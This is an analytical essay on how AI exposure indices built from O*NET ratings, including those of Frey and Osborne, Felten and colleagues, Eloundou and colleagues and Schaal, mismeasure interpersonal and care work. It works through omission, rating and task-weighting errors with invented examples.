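Cain's remedy for unreliable ratings was to have several analysts rate each job independently, and O*NET uses eight to rate skills. If one analyst's ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k independent analysts' ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so averaging eight analysts would raise a poor reliability of 0.4 to 0.84.

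O*NET would publish the aide's score of 63 for Social Perceptiveness if four analysts answered 3 and four answered 4. If one of the eight changed their answer by a point, the score would move by about 3 points out of 100, so a difference that small between two occupations could easily be due to one analyst's answer.

The formula works only for mistakes that the analysts make independently. If all eight underrate the same thing, averaging keeps the mistake and makes the result look more certain. This could happen here because the analysts don't learn about a job by doing it. According to Tippins and Hilton, the analysts receive updated data from the worker surveys. If those data include "Bathe patients" but leave out calming them, eight careful analysts can agree on a rating for Social Perceptiveness that is too low. An omission from the task list could then lower a rating that researchers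 might use to make up for that omission.

Analysts can agree with one another without being right about what a job requires. Before the Dictionary's third edition, according to Cain, eight analysts at headquarters rated about 4,000 common jobs from written descriptions, and the program compared their aptitude ratings with those of analysts who had watched similar jobs. The median correlation was 0.90, which the program took as proof that descriptions were enough. The same study had found that the ratings agreed rather poorly with workers' scores on aptitude tests, but those in charge ignored that result.

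Workers who rate their own jobs know about the calming, but an aide has probably never been an ambassador or an emergency nurse, and has to guess where their own work belongs on the scale. The 2010 panel noted that analysts, workers and experts each introduce a different source of error, and that the overall effect on O*NET's accuracy was unclear. This matters particularly for interpersonal work because O*NET divides the ratings among these groups. Workers or experts rate Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others, while analysts rate Negotiation. If a job scores high on one and low on the other, the difference may come from the job or from who rated it.

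### Discretion belongs to the whole job

The Dictionary never rated discretion separately. Sidney Fine, who helped develop the grades for data, people and things, said they reflected both skill and how far a worker's duties were "prescribed versus discretionary". Cain objected that complexity, skill and autonomy are related but not the same.

O*NET rates judgement separately from discretion. Judgment and Decision Making is the skill of weighing the costs and benefits of possible actions. Freedom to Make Decisions concerns how much a worker may decide without supervision, and Determine Tasks, Priorities and Goals concerns how far workers set their own work. The distinction is useful in cases like that of an aide who still needs judgement but has lost discretion because her agency insists on a hair wash at every visit.

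O*NET does not attach any of these ratings to individual tasks. For care, a researcher can partly work around this, because O*NET's links between tasks and work activities show which of an aide's tasks come under Assisting and Caring for Others. Freedom to Make Decisions has no such links, only one set of answers for the occupation that covers everything the worker does.

A child protection worker has much more discretion in some tasks than in others. The law may require a visit within a day and a report in a fixed format, which leaves the worker almost nothing to decide. But whether a child goes home that night may depend almost entirely on how the worker reads the mother. A single rating of "some freedom" is a fair average but doesn't describe either kind of task well. Anyone who wanted an exposure score to treat discretionary tasks differently would have to apply that rating to both the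 report and the decision about the child.

The average also hides differences between workers. Home health aides rate their freedom at about 3.5 out of 5 on average, a little above the middle of the scale, but their answers vary widely. Some aides decide for themselves and others follow a plan, perhaps because they work for different agencies. An occupation in which everyone has moderate freedom could have the same average.

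### Combining the ratings

Economists and psychologists seldom use one of these items alone. The best-known combination comes from David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), which averages four O*NET skills: Coordination, Negotiation, Persuasion and Social Perceptiveness. Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012.

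The choice of skills follows from Deming's theory, in which team members trade tasks so that each does what they are best at, and social skill makes the trading easier. The theory fits a hospital ward or a software company well, but it less obviously fits an aide who works alone in a client's home and has no colleague to trade with. The average omits both Service Orientation and Assisting and Caring for Others.

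Deming also gives some evidence that the measure is valid. In surveys that followed young Americans into work, people with better social skills were more likely to work in jobs that scored high on it, and their skills raised their pay more in those jobs. But the ratings came from O*NET's 1998 release, which used data from analysts, and Tippins and Hilton describe O*NET's earlier data as based on the Dictionary. This well-known measure of social skill may therefore partly reflect the Dictionary, whose people grade mostly picked out managers.

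Glomb, Kammeyer-Mueller and Rotundo (2004), in *Emotional Labor Demands and Compensating Wage Differentials*, used O*NET ratings to measure emotional labour, which is closer to an aide's experience. Emotional labour is the work of managing one's feelings and how one shows them as part of the job, such as staying calm while a client shouts. They found that greater emotional demands went with higher pay in intellectually demanding jobs and with lower pay in other jobs.

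This makes pay a bad test of whether an interpersonal rating is accurate. A measure of emotional demands would seem to work well for psychologists and fail for childcare workers if it were checked against wages. But the measure might be equally accurate for both, with employers paying for emotional demands in one job but not the other.

The three jobs from the Dictionary show how much a job's score depends on the choice of items. A sales manager uses all four of Deming's skills, with staff as well as customers. A childcare worker depends above all on Social Perceptiveness, because a two-year-old can say very little about what is wrong. Suppose analysts gave the manager a 4 for the importance of each skill, and gave the childcare worker a 5 for Social Perceptiveness and a 3 for each of the others. The manager would average 4 and the childcare worker 3.5, even though the childcare worker has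 the highest possible rating for the skill the job most needs. A registered nurse, who has to coordinate with doctors and other nurses as well as read patients, could average the same as the manager.

Assisting and Caring for Others would probably reverse the order, putting the nurse and the childcare worker well ahead of the manager. But it would do little to separate the nurse from the childcare worker, because it counts both setting up a drip and comforting a child who misses his father, which have little in common except that someone needs help.

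O*NET's ratings are least informative about discretion. A sales manager who can approve a discount knows that doing so is a decision, and will probably think of it when a questionnaire asks about freedom. A childcare worker decides many times an hour whether a crying child needs comfort, food, sleep or a minute alone. Nobody has to approve these choices, and the worker may not think of them as decisions. When asked how much freedom the job allows, the worker may well think of the fixed times for lunch and naps and answer "limited".

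## How exposure scores treat interpersonal items

A childcare worker's small decisions can affect an exposure score only if the formula includes them. Researchers have built these formulas in very different ways, which greatly affects the scores for interpersonal work. If an aide's job involved more talking to clients, it would tend to look less exposed on one well-known score and more exposed on another. A third score might not change, because its raters had instructions to count such work as unexposed.

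### Social skill as an obstacle to automation

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the best-known early score, first as a working paper in 2013 and then as a 2017 article, *The Future of Employment*. They began with what they thought computers could not yet do, which was to handle irregular objects in untidy places, to be creative, and to deal with people. They chose nine O*NET ratings to stand for these obstacles:

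| Obstacle | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger Dexterity; Manual Dexterity; Cramped Work Space, Awkward Positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; Fine Arts |
| Social intelligence | Social Perceptiveness; Negotiation; Persuasion; Assisting and Caring for Others |

Frey and Osborne then met with a group of machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations by hand, with a 1 if computers could do the whole job and a 0 if not. A statistical model learned from these labels how the nine ratings went with automation, and gave a probability to each of 702 occupations:

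P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

Here x is the occupation's nine ratings, and f is a smooth curve that the model fits to the 70 labels, so that occupations with similar ratings get similar probabilities. The ratings have no fixed weights, so an extra point of Persuasion can change the probability a lot for one occupation and hardly at all for another, depending on which labelled occupations have similar ratings.

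Social occupations scored low because of how the group labelled occupations for the model. Its members already regarded social intelligence as an obstacle to automation, and they labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. The equation itself does not require social skill to lower the score. If the group had labelled nurses and negotiators as automatable, the model would have rated social jobs as at risk. The low scores are therefore an expert guess from the early 2010s, which the model extended from 70 occupations to 702.

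Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to half of the labels and predicting the other half. It ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about nine times in ten. This is good evidence that the nine ratings can reproduce the group's opinions, but the test doesn't measure whether those opinions were right.

Frey and Osborne used O*NET's level ratings instead of its importance ratings, so any bias in the level scales towards prestigious settings also affects their scores. If that bias lowers the rating for an aide's persuasion, the job looks easier to automate. They gave home health aides a 0.39 probability of automation and personal care aides, who do much the same work with less medical care, a probability of 0.74. It is hard to believe that one of these jobs was nearly twice as likely to be automated as the other.

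### Talking as an ability

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) started from AI's successes instead of its obstacles. They took ten applications in which AI had made measurable progress, including image recognition, translation, speech recognition, language modelling and strategy games. They then asked online gig workers whether each application was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. The share who said yes is the strength of the link, x. An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its links to the ten applications:

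A_j = x_1j + x_2j + … + x_10j

An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, in which an ability counts for more if the job needs it at a high level (L) and if it is important to the job (I):

Score_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

None of the ten applications involves dealing with a person's feelings, and O*NET's abilities leave out social skill. Caring can therefore affect the score only through proxies, most obviously Oral Expression and Oral Comprehension. Problem Sensitivity, the ability to tell that something is wrong, covers part of what an aide does when a client seems weaker than last week.

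The formula does not use task statements, such as the aide's one on talking and reading to patients, so we have to identify the abilities the work uses. Talking and reading aloud use Oral Comprehension, Oral Expression, Speech Clarity and Written Comprehension. Each is clearly related to language modelling, speech recognition or machine reading.

Suppose an aide's job used only two abilities, Oral Expression, with an exposure of 6, and Static Strength, with an exposure of 1 (all numbers here are invented). If both have an importance of 4 and a level of 4, each gets a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, and the job's score is (6 × 16 + 1 × 16) / 32 = 3.5. Now suppose the agency takes on lonelier clients, and the importance of Oral Expression rises to 5 because conversation matters more. Its weight becomes 5 × 4 = 20, and the score rises to (6 × 20 + 1 × 16) / 36, or about 3.8.

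The aide now looks more exposed because the job involves more conversation. Real scores average over many abilities, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction. In the published scores, genetic counsellors, who explain inherited risks to worried families, rank as the most exposed occupation and dancers as the least. With Frey and Osborne's model, by contrast, a job that rates higher on caring and social perceptiveness would tend to look less exposed.

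Felten and colleagues meant exposure to cover help as well as replacement, so a high score for genetic counsellors is plausible, since AI may well help them a lot with reading research and drafting letters. But the score can't separate explaining a test result clearly from noticing that the patient has stopped listening, because both come under oral ability.

### Adding the setting back in

Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund proposed a correction in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023). They argued that where mistakes are serious or work happens face to face, society is less likely to let AI act without supervision, so AI would more often assist the worker than replace them. They measured this with a complementarity index, θ, and used it to shrink the score of Felten and colleagues:

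Adjusted score = score × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

θ_min is the lowest value of θ in any occupation, so the least protected occupation keeps its original score. If an occupation's θ is 0.25 above the minimum, its exposure falls by a quarter.

The index averages six groups of O*NET ratings, nearly all of them from work context:

| Group | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussions; public speaking |
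| Responsibility | For outcomes; for other people's health and safety |
| Physical conditions | Closeness to other people; work outdoors in all weathers |
| Criticality | Consequence of errors; freedom to make decisions; frequency of decisions |
| Routine | Degree of automation; how structured the work is |
| Skills | Job zone, meaning how much preparation the job needs |

This accounts for several things that a score based on abilities leaves out. An aide's score now partly reflects working close to a sick person and being responsible for that person's safety. It also reflects discretion, but only through O*NET's general rating of freedom.

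Closeness to people counts for less as protection than it might, because it is averaged with exposure to bad weather. A home care aide who works indoors, almost touching the client all day, would score near the top on closeness and near the bottom on weather, for an average around the middle. A roofer could reach the same average with the opposite scores. The skills group also counts against the aide, since home care needs little formal preparation. A surgeon and an aide may have equally intimate contact with a patient, but the surgeon's long training counts as further protection.

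The adjustment also changes the meaning of the score, which now depends partly on whether a society will let a machine make decisions about a sick person. That is a matter of law and custom, and it could change even if the technology didn't. Pizzinelli and colleagues were open about this, but a reader who sees a low adjusted score for nurses can't tell whether AI is bad at nursing or hospitals wouldn't allow it.

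### Rating tasks one at a time

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, the working paper behind their 2024 article, went back to the tasks. They asked whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. The rubric for raters has four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0 | No exposure: the model does not save half the time, or quality falls |
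| E1 | Direct exposure: a chat window such as ChatGPT is enough |
| E2 | The model alone is not enough, but software built on it could save half the time |
| E3 | The model needs to be combined with a system that can view, caption and create images |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for the analysis, and computed three scores for each occupation from the share of its tasks under each label:

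- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

α covers what a chatbot could do by itself and ζ what it could do with all the software that raters could imagine. β, the main measure, counts a task at half if someone would have to build the software first. Core tasks generally get twice the weight of supplemental ones. On β, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with more than half exposed.

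The rubric's most important instruction for interpersonal work is to label a task E0, or unexposed, if it needs "a high degree of human interaction", such as demonstrating something in person. This applies whether or not a model could save time on the interaction. A rater who decides that comforting a family needs a lot of human interaction has to mark it as unexposed, even if they think a chatbot would do it rather well. A score of zero on such tasks therefore reflects the instruction and isn't evidence that language models can't do the work.

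The rater has to decide how much interaction counts as a "high degree". One of the rubric's worked examples seems to contradict the instruction, because it labels negotiating purchases or contracts E2 even though that work is highly interactive. The stated reason is that each side could write down its point of view and give it to a language model to settle the dispute, although many people would have to agree to work that way. The rubric's list of possible software also includes a tool that gives customer service agents suggested replies in real time. A rater could therefore take the instruction to cover only work done in the same room, or any work that depends on another person's reactions, and a telephone counsellor would get very different scores under the two readings.

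The label for the aide's statement about conversation can depend on which activity the rater has in mind. A chat window alone would not halve the time, because the aide would still be sitting with the client, so the label cannot be E1. Under the interaction rule it is E0, and the statement adds nothing to α, β or ζ. But a rater who thought mainly of reading aloud could reasonably choose E2, since software can read a newspaper to someone while the aide does the washing-up. If the aide's 17 statements had equal weight, changing this label from E0 to E2 would raise β by about 0.03 and ζ by about 0.06.

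Two other parts of the test would have made interpersonal tasks hard to score even without the rule. A task counts as exposed only if quality stays the same, which Eloundou and colleagues take to mean that the recipient "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". A rater can judge that for a memo. But a client who wants company may enjoy talking to a machine, tolerate it or feel insulted by it, and a rater who has never met the client can't tell which.

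The other difficulty is that the test is based on time saved. Everyone benefits if writing up a visit takes half as long. But if an aide spends an hour keeping a lonely client company, cutting that to half an hour gives the client less company, however well the software prepared the aide. To apply the test, the rater has to assume the conversation has some other purpose, such as keeping the client alert, and ask whether the aide could achieve it sooner. O*NET's wording encourages this because it gives the conversation a health-related purpose.

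Eloundou and colleagues also found that writing and programming skills were associated with higher exposure scores, and science and critical thinking with lower ones. They used O*NET's basic skills, which include Active Listening but not Social Perceptiveness, Persuasion or Negotiation, so the analysis doesn't show how the scores vary with social skill. If a similar analysis of social skills found a negative relationship, at least part of it would come from the interaction rule.

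### How far raters agree

Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 apply nearly the same rubric. The researchers themselves labelled the activities that clearly needed physical work or dexterity. Contractors who had experience of reviewing language-model output for OpenAI labelled the others. The main comparison came out like this:

| Measure | Same rating from people and GPT-4 | Correlation |
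|---|---|---|
| α (chatbot alone) | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| β (software at half weight) | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| ζ (software at full weight) | 82.1% | 0.65 |

People and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks for α (direct exposure), which is not much better than chance. People marked about 15% of tasks as directly exposed and GPT-4 marked about 14%, so random labels at those rates would have agreed on about 75% of tasks, mostly because both would have been "no". The labels agreed much better on whether a task was exposed at all once software was allowed. This suggests that people's and GPT-4's labels were similar for work a language model might eventually affect, but not for work it could already do alone.

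The wording of the rubric also affected the ratings. When GPT-4 rated the same tasks with two versions of the prompt, its two sets of α ratings had a correlation of only 0.61. Eloundou and colleagues had also adjusted the prompt to match a sample of their own labels, so the agreement between GPT-4 and people was not wholly independent.

The table comparing human and GPT-4 ratings has no separate figures for interpersonal tasks, so agreement on those tasks could be much lower than average without anyone noticing. If one task in ten were mainly interpersonal, and people and GPT-4 disagreed on all of those but agreed on everything else, they would still agree on 90% of all tasks.

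Exposure scores may be less reliable for interpersonal tasks. Eloundou and colleagues did not study disagreements in the ratings rigorously, but they noticed that people and the model tended to have trouble rating three kinds of task. The first was work that software already automates, such as making reservations. The second was work in which several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings and negotiations. The third was work in which rules or norms call for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling.

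The rubric gives conflicting guidance on counselling. The interaction rule suggests E0, but another worked example labels an allergist's prescribing as E2, on the grounds that a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription while a human makes the final decision. A rater could apply the same reasoning to a counsellor, with the model suggesting what to say and the counsellor deciding whether to say it.

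Exposure measures are supposed to leave out the social, legal and ethical factors that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues connect with adoption. But the interaction rule and the question of whether recipients would care bring some of those factors in, mostly for interpersonal work. The resulting scores therefore can't be read as a clean estimate of what AI can do or as a forecast of what people will accept.

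The human raters mostly labelled O*NET's detailed activities, often without knowing which occupations an activity belonged to. This matters for interpersonal work because giving advice to clients could mean a tax adviser explaining a form or a counsellor talking to someone whose husband has just died. Eloundou and colleagues collected extra labels, with the occupation attached, where the disagreement was large. They acknowledge that good labels would need to come from workers in those occupations, or at least from people who know the work in depth.

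Averaging task scores by occupation brings human and GPT-4 ratings closer together, because errors on different tasks can cancel out. Averaging helps less if the errors all go in the same direction. A school counsellor's task list is full of items that raise the same question about human interaction, so a rater who reads the rule strictly will score nearly all of them zero.

Scores from different methods agree even less than raters do. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with several earlier ones at once, an older version of the score by Felten and colleagues had almost no relationship with theirs, and Frey and Osborne's had a negative one. They suggest that differences in method could explain this, since those earlier scores start from abilities or whole occupations. One of the largest differences between the methods is how they treat interpersonal work.

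### Scoring tacit knowledge

More recent rubrics are designed not to depend on what a particular model could do in a particular year. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had AI models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four features that should affect how easily any AI could learn them. The index starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, can be very hard for machines, which do well at things people find hard, such as chess.

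| Feature | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Performance variance | People differ greatly at skills that evolved late, such as mathematics, and these are easier for AI |
| Data abundance | AI learns a task more easily if there is a lot of digital data about it |
| Tacit knowledge | AI finds it harder to learn what people know but can't put into words |
| Algorithmic efficiency gap | Evolution has tuned the brain for some tasks, such as controlling movement, in ways that neural networks lack |

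This scoring method has no rule about human interaction, so an interpersonal task gets a low exposure score only if its other features lead to one. Calming a frightened client probably has two such features. Few people record what happens in a client's bathroom, and an experienced aide may be unable to explain how they knew when to stop talking.

Performance variance is less clear. Nearly everyone can recognize a frightened face, which suggests an old skill that is hard for AI. But aides differ a lot in how well they get a frightened person into a bath, and by Schaal's reasoning that would make the task easier for AI. The rating depends on whether the rater considers only recognizing the fear or the whole task of bathing the person.

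Including tacit knowledge is an improvement for studying care, because it covers skills that task lists tend to omit. However, the AI that scores it works from those same task lists. Tacit knowledge is hard to rate from any written description, especially one as short as "Bathe patients", which mentions nothing that an aide would find hard to put into words. The model has to fill in the details from general knowledge, so its rating may be based on a cooperative client as easily as a frightened one.

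In Schaal's results, management occupations are among the most exposed, along with science and engineering, while maintenance, farming and construction are the least. Frey and Osborne's model put most managers at low risk, largely because the job takes persuasion and negotiation. Schaal found that the index had no positive relationship with scores from before language models, and suggests that the pattern of automation has changed. That may be true, but some of the reversal probably comes from dropping the assumption that dealing with people is an obstacle to automation.

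Schaal's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, despite a completely different prompt, and scores from different reasoning models agree at above 0.8. Schaal takes this as evidence that AI ratings are robust, and they do seem to be for the general pattern. But a correlation of 0.72 means that the two sets share about half of their variation, and a good part of that could come from easy contrasts, such as between writing reports and laying bricks. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges, because the models have learned from much of the same text, including what people have written about which jobs AI can't do.

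### What robots leave over

Language models cover only part of what AI might do in a job like home care, where most of the work is physical. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 2026) scores tasks by how well existing robots can perform them. It found that robots can do about three quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34% of US working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but nursing is not, since existing robots can do little of the work even in highly controlled settings.

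According to a Korean news report, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), the index classifies robots by where they can work: only in places designed for them, such as an assembly line; in fairly orderly places, such as a warehouse; or in unpredictable places, such as a road. A client's bathroom would surely count as unpredictable. The report attributes nursing's low exposure to direct contact with patients and delicate work with the hands.

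Anthropic also considered robots and language models together, and concluded that one or the other could affect about 80% of working time. It described the rest as either "highly interpersonal" or requiring physical skills that robots lack.

The Korean report's figures give a rough idea of how large the interpersonal part is. Physical tasks take up 46% of working time, and robots can do 34 percentage points of that, which leaves 12. About 20% of working time goes on work that neither robots nor language models can do. Even if this includes all 12 points of the remaining physical work, at least 8 points of it are non-physical. That is roughly a seventh of all non-physical work, and presumably most of it is what Anthropic means by highly interpersonal.

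The basis for deciding that language models do not reach this work matters a great deal. Anthropic tested the claim about robots against what robots can do, but its key findings do not include the test for language models. That test may have relied on the 2023 ratings, since Anthropic uses them in a separate measure, "observed exposure". This measure counts a task as covered only if a language model could do it in theory and people use Claude for it at work. Anthropic also uses β, from Eloundou and colleagues, as its comparison for theoretical capability.

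The totals also fit. If 80% of working time is exposed to language models or robots, and 34% is exposed to robots, then 46% is exposed to language models alone. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters marked 47% of tasks as exposed once software was included. The match may be a coincidence, because the 46% is a share of working time and the 47% is a share of tasks.

If the robot index took its language-model scores from the 2023 labels, the work it leaves unexposed is interpersonal partly because the labelling instructions said to mark interactive tasks as E0. The finding that highly interpersonal work is not exposed to AI would then be circular. If Anthropic rated the tasks afresh, the finding would be real evidence about current systems. Until the source of those scores is clear, the 80% figure is much better evidence about drivers than about counsellors.

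Even so, robots are not a near-term prospect for most jobs. Anthropic estimates that they cost less than human labour for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if prices kept falling at past rates.

### Rules written for text-only models

The interaction rule made sense when Eloundou and colleagues wrote it. They told raters to imagine a model that took in and produced text, with room for about 2,000 words of context. That is perhaps a quarter of an hour of speech, so the model could not have kept track of a long conversation or remembered a visit from the previous week. The image system they allowed for could not process video. Such a model could draft a leaflet for a worried family, but could not hear whether a family member was crying.

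The rule also reduced guesswork. The raters knew language models well but knew little about most of the occupations. Without the rule, they would have had to decide for themselves whether a chatbot could comfort a dying patient as well as a nurse does. The rule at least made their answers more consistent, and it kept the researchers from making large claims about work they had not studied.

Its weakness is that it puts together tasks that were out of reach for different reasons. Systems that can hold a spoken conversation, follow live video and carry out a series of steps in other software remove some of those reasons and leave others:

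| Task | Obstacle for a text-only model | With voice, video and software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calming an angry caller | The caller is speaking | AI can hold the conversation, and can issue a refund if the company permits it |
| Reading aloud to a client | The model has no voice | AI can do the reading; whether it counts as company depends on the client |
| Showing a client how to use a walking frame | The model can't demonstrate or watch | AI can show a video and comment on the client's attempt, but can't catch a fall |
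| Getting a frightened client into the bath | The model can't speak, see or touch | AI might help with the talking, but someone still has to do the washing |
| Deciding whether a child can stay at home | The model can't visit, and has no legal authority | AI can organise the file; the authority stays with the social worker |

In 2023 a rater could reasonably have put all five tasks under E0 (no exposure). Only the bath and the walking frame still require someone to be physically present. The decision about the child depends on who has the right to make it, and the reading depends on what the client wants from it. A new set of ratings that kept the rubric's old wording would hide these differences and make interpersonal work as a whole look less exposed to AI than it is.

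A researcher can't correct for this by choosing a different summary score, because a task that raters marked E0 counts as zero in all of them. β gives E2 tasks half weight because they depend on software that still had to be built. Much of that software now exists, which is a reason to use ζ, the score that counts those tasks in full. Switching to ζ would raise the exposure of office work, however, and so widen the gap between office work and interpersonal work without anyone having reassessed the interpersonal tasks.

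Newer wordings are somewhat better. The rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* requires raters to consider whether text or actions on a computer could replace the interaction. But it doesn't mention speech, and it doesn't specify whether a replacement only has to hold the conversation or also has to help the client.

A more direct approach would be to test AI's social ability instead of assuming it. Putka and colleagues point to OECD indicators that grade AI in nine areas, including social interaction. Researchers could link those grades to interpersonal tasks, as Felten and colleagues linked their ten applications to abilities, and update the exposure scores as AI systems changed. They would still have to decide separately whether a task requires someone to be physically present and whether the other person minds who or what is talking to them.

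## The direction and size of the bias in occupation scores

Exposure scores can make an interpersonal job look too safe or too exposed, depending on what its task list leaves out, how raters treat the tasks that involve other people, and how much each task counts. Simple algebra shows which conditions produce each error and how large the error can be. For hands-on care jobs, the maximum error is quite small in one direction.

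### Omission error

Omission error comes from work that people do but the task list lacks. To see its effect alone, assume that raters have judged every listed task correctly. Let L be the average exposure of the listed work, U the average exposure of the unlisted work, and m the unlisted share of the job. Then:

True exposure = (1 − m) × L + m × U

The published score is simply L, so:

Omission error = L − true exposure = m × (L − U)

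A positive error means that the job looks too exposed, and a negative error means that it looks too safe.

Suppose a hypothetical home care job has a listed exposure of 0.40, but a quarter of the work is missing from its task list. If the missing work is comforting clients, with an exposure of 0.10, the true value is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.325, so the listed score is too high by 0.075. If it is record-keeping, with an exposure of 0.90, the true value is 0.525, and the listed score is too low by 0.125.

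Exposure is always between 0 and 1, so the listed score limits the error in each direction. The TaskNet interviews in six occupations give a rough value of m. O*NET's lists covered 79% of the tasks that a new group of workers reported. That suggests an m of about 0.21 for those occupations, although a share of reported tasks is not the same as a share of working time.

| Listed exposure | Most the job can look too exposed | Most it can look too safe |
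|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

If an aide's job scores 0.10, leaving out the trust-building and the waiting can inflate the score by at most 0.02, because the score is so low. Such omissions are a much bigger concern for jobs with middling or high scores, such as selling insurance, whose task lists may be full of preparing quotes and filling in forms.

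Omission can also exaggerate the difference in exposure between jobs. Suppose that a fifth of each job's work is missing from its task list and that this missing work always has an exposure of 0.35. A care job listed at 0.10 would have a true value of 0.15, and an office job listed at 0.70 would have a true value of 0.63. The lists would understate the care job's exposure and overstate the office job's, even though they omitted the same kind of work from both. TaskNet's revised estimates did move in both directions, as the formula predicts.

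### Rating error

Raters also misjudge tasks that are on the list. Let r be the average rating error, with each task weighted as in the score, and let L now be the exposure that correct ratings would give. The published score is L + r, and its total error is:

Total error = r + m × (L − U)

For interpersonal tasks, r can have either sign. It is negative if raters follow the rule in the Eloundou rubric and score zero for an interaction that AI could speed up. It is positive if they give credit for the words in an interaction and overlook the rest. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, GPT-4's 2023 labels marked a phlebotomist task, explaining to patients how the sample will be taken, as directly exposed. A chatbot can write that explanation, but the phlebotomist still has to give it in person to a nervous patient.

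The two errors can cancel. In the invented home care job, suppose that the missing quarter is comforting clients, and that 15% of the listed work is a conversation task that raters have marked as zero but whose true exposure is 0.50. Then r is −0.15 × 0.50 = −0.075, which offsets the omission error of 0.075, so the published score of 0.325 is correct.

| Version of the score | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
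| As published, with both errors | 0.325 | 0 |
| With only the ratings corrected | 0.40 | 0.075 too high |
| With only the missing work added | 0.27 | 0.06 too low |
| With both corrected | 0.325 | 0 |

Correcting either error alone makes this score less accurate. This is a practical problem because ratings are likely to improve faster than task lists. Having a new language model rate the old list is much cheaper than surveying workers again. The errors can also add up. If the missing quarter were record-keeping, the published score would still be 0.325, but the true value would be 0.525.

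### How much each task counts

An occupation's score can still be wrong when its task list is complete and every task is rated perfectly, if the tasks are weighted wrongly. Importance ratings are a poor guide to how much time each task takes, and weighting every task equally is worse for a job in which two or three tasks fill most of the day.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, a February working paper from MIT, estimated weights from O*NET's frequency ratings. They converted each answer into a number of times per year, from 1 for "Yearly or less" through 260 for "Daily" to 2,080 for "Hourly or more", and counted workers who don't do the task as zero. Averaging over workers gives an expected yearly count for each task. Dividing that by the total for all the occupation's tasks gives the task's share of the work:

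Task share = yearly count for the task / sum of yearly counts for all tasks in the occupation

On average, the three most frequent tasks made up about 31% of an occupation's work. The choice of weights also changed the results of Bouquet and Sheffi's wage analysis, in which jobs concentrated in a few tasks paid more with weights based on frequency but less with weights based on importance ratings.

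They then combined the shares with GPT-4's labels under the Eloundou rubric and with employment data. Work that a chatbot alone could speed up accounted for 15% of labour input, and work that needed software built on a language model accounted for 42%. Nearly a third of that 42% was interpersonal cognitive work, such as negotiating, selling, consulting and managing a team.

Their detailed figures differ sharply between types of interpersonal work. The last two columns below use the Eloundou study's β, which counts software-dependent exposure at half weight, and ζ, which counts it in full.

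| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents | Unexposed | Chatbot alone | With software | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal, cognitive | 18.5 million | 33% | 6% | 62% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Interpersonal, hands-on | 4.5 million | 82% | 5% | 12% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| All work in the analysis | 83.6 million | 43% | 15% | 42% | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Interpersonal cognitive work is about as exposed as work in general on β, and more exposed on ζ. GPT-4 labelled most of the negotiating and managing as work that software could speed up, and most of the hands-on work as unexposed, so the rule about human interaction did not lead it to mark all dealings with people as zero. The scores therefore make some interpersonal jobs, such as nursing assistant, look fairly safe, but not others, such as sales manager.

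The headline numbers also depend heavily on how much credit software-dependent exposure gets. *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports that, on the Eloundou scores, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 if this exposure gets no credit, 36.2 million if it gets half credit, and 74.1 million if it gets full credit. The paper treats the amount of credit as a choice that no evidence about AI can settle, since it depends on how much unbuilt software should count as exposure today. Scores for interpersonal cognitive work are especially sensitive to this choice because so little of that work is exposed to a chatbot alone.

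The hands-on figures are less certain than the cognitive ones. A language model assigned each task to a single kind of work, and its hands-on interpersonal group includes waiting tables and cutting hair as well as caregiving. The resulting occupation shares had a correlation of only 0.31 with an older measure of the same kind of work, compared with 0.77 for interpersonal cognitive work. The analysis also covers only about 65% of US labour input, because many occupations lacked usable survey answers or a match in the employment data.

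### Frequency without duration

O*NET records how often workers do a task but not how long it takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that every occurrence of every task in an occupation lasts equally long. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to work that people do rarely but for long stretches.

The assumption is a particular problem for care work, where long periods of contact alternate with brief routine tasks all day. Suppose an aide has only two tasks, a 40-minute bath once a day and a two-minute note every hour. Over a year, the frequency method counts 260 baths and 2,080 notes, giving the bath 11% of the weight and the notes 89%. But in an eight-hour day the bath takes 40 minutes and the notes take 16, so their true shares of task time are 71% and 29%. If AI could do all of the notes and none of the bath, the job would score 0.89 instead of 0.29.

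Other jobs would have the opposite error. For example, a night worker in a care home who checks on residents every hour but spends most of the shift writing one long report would get an AI exposure score that is too low.

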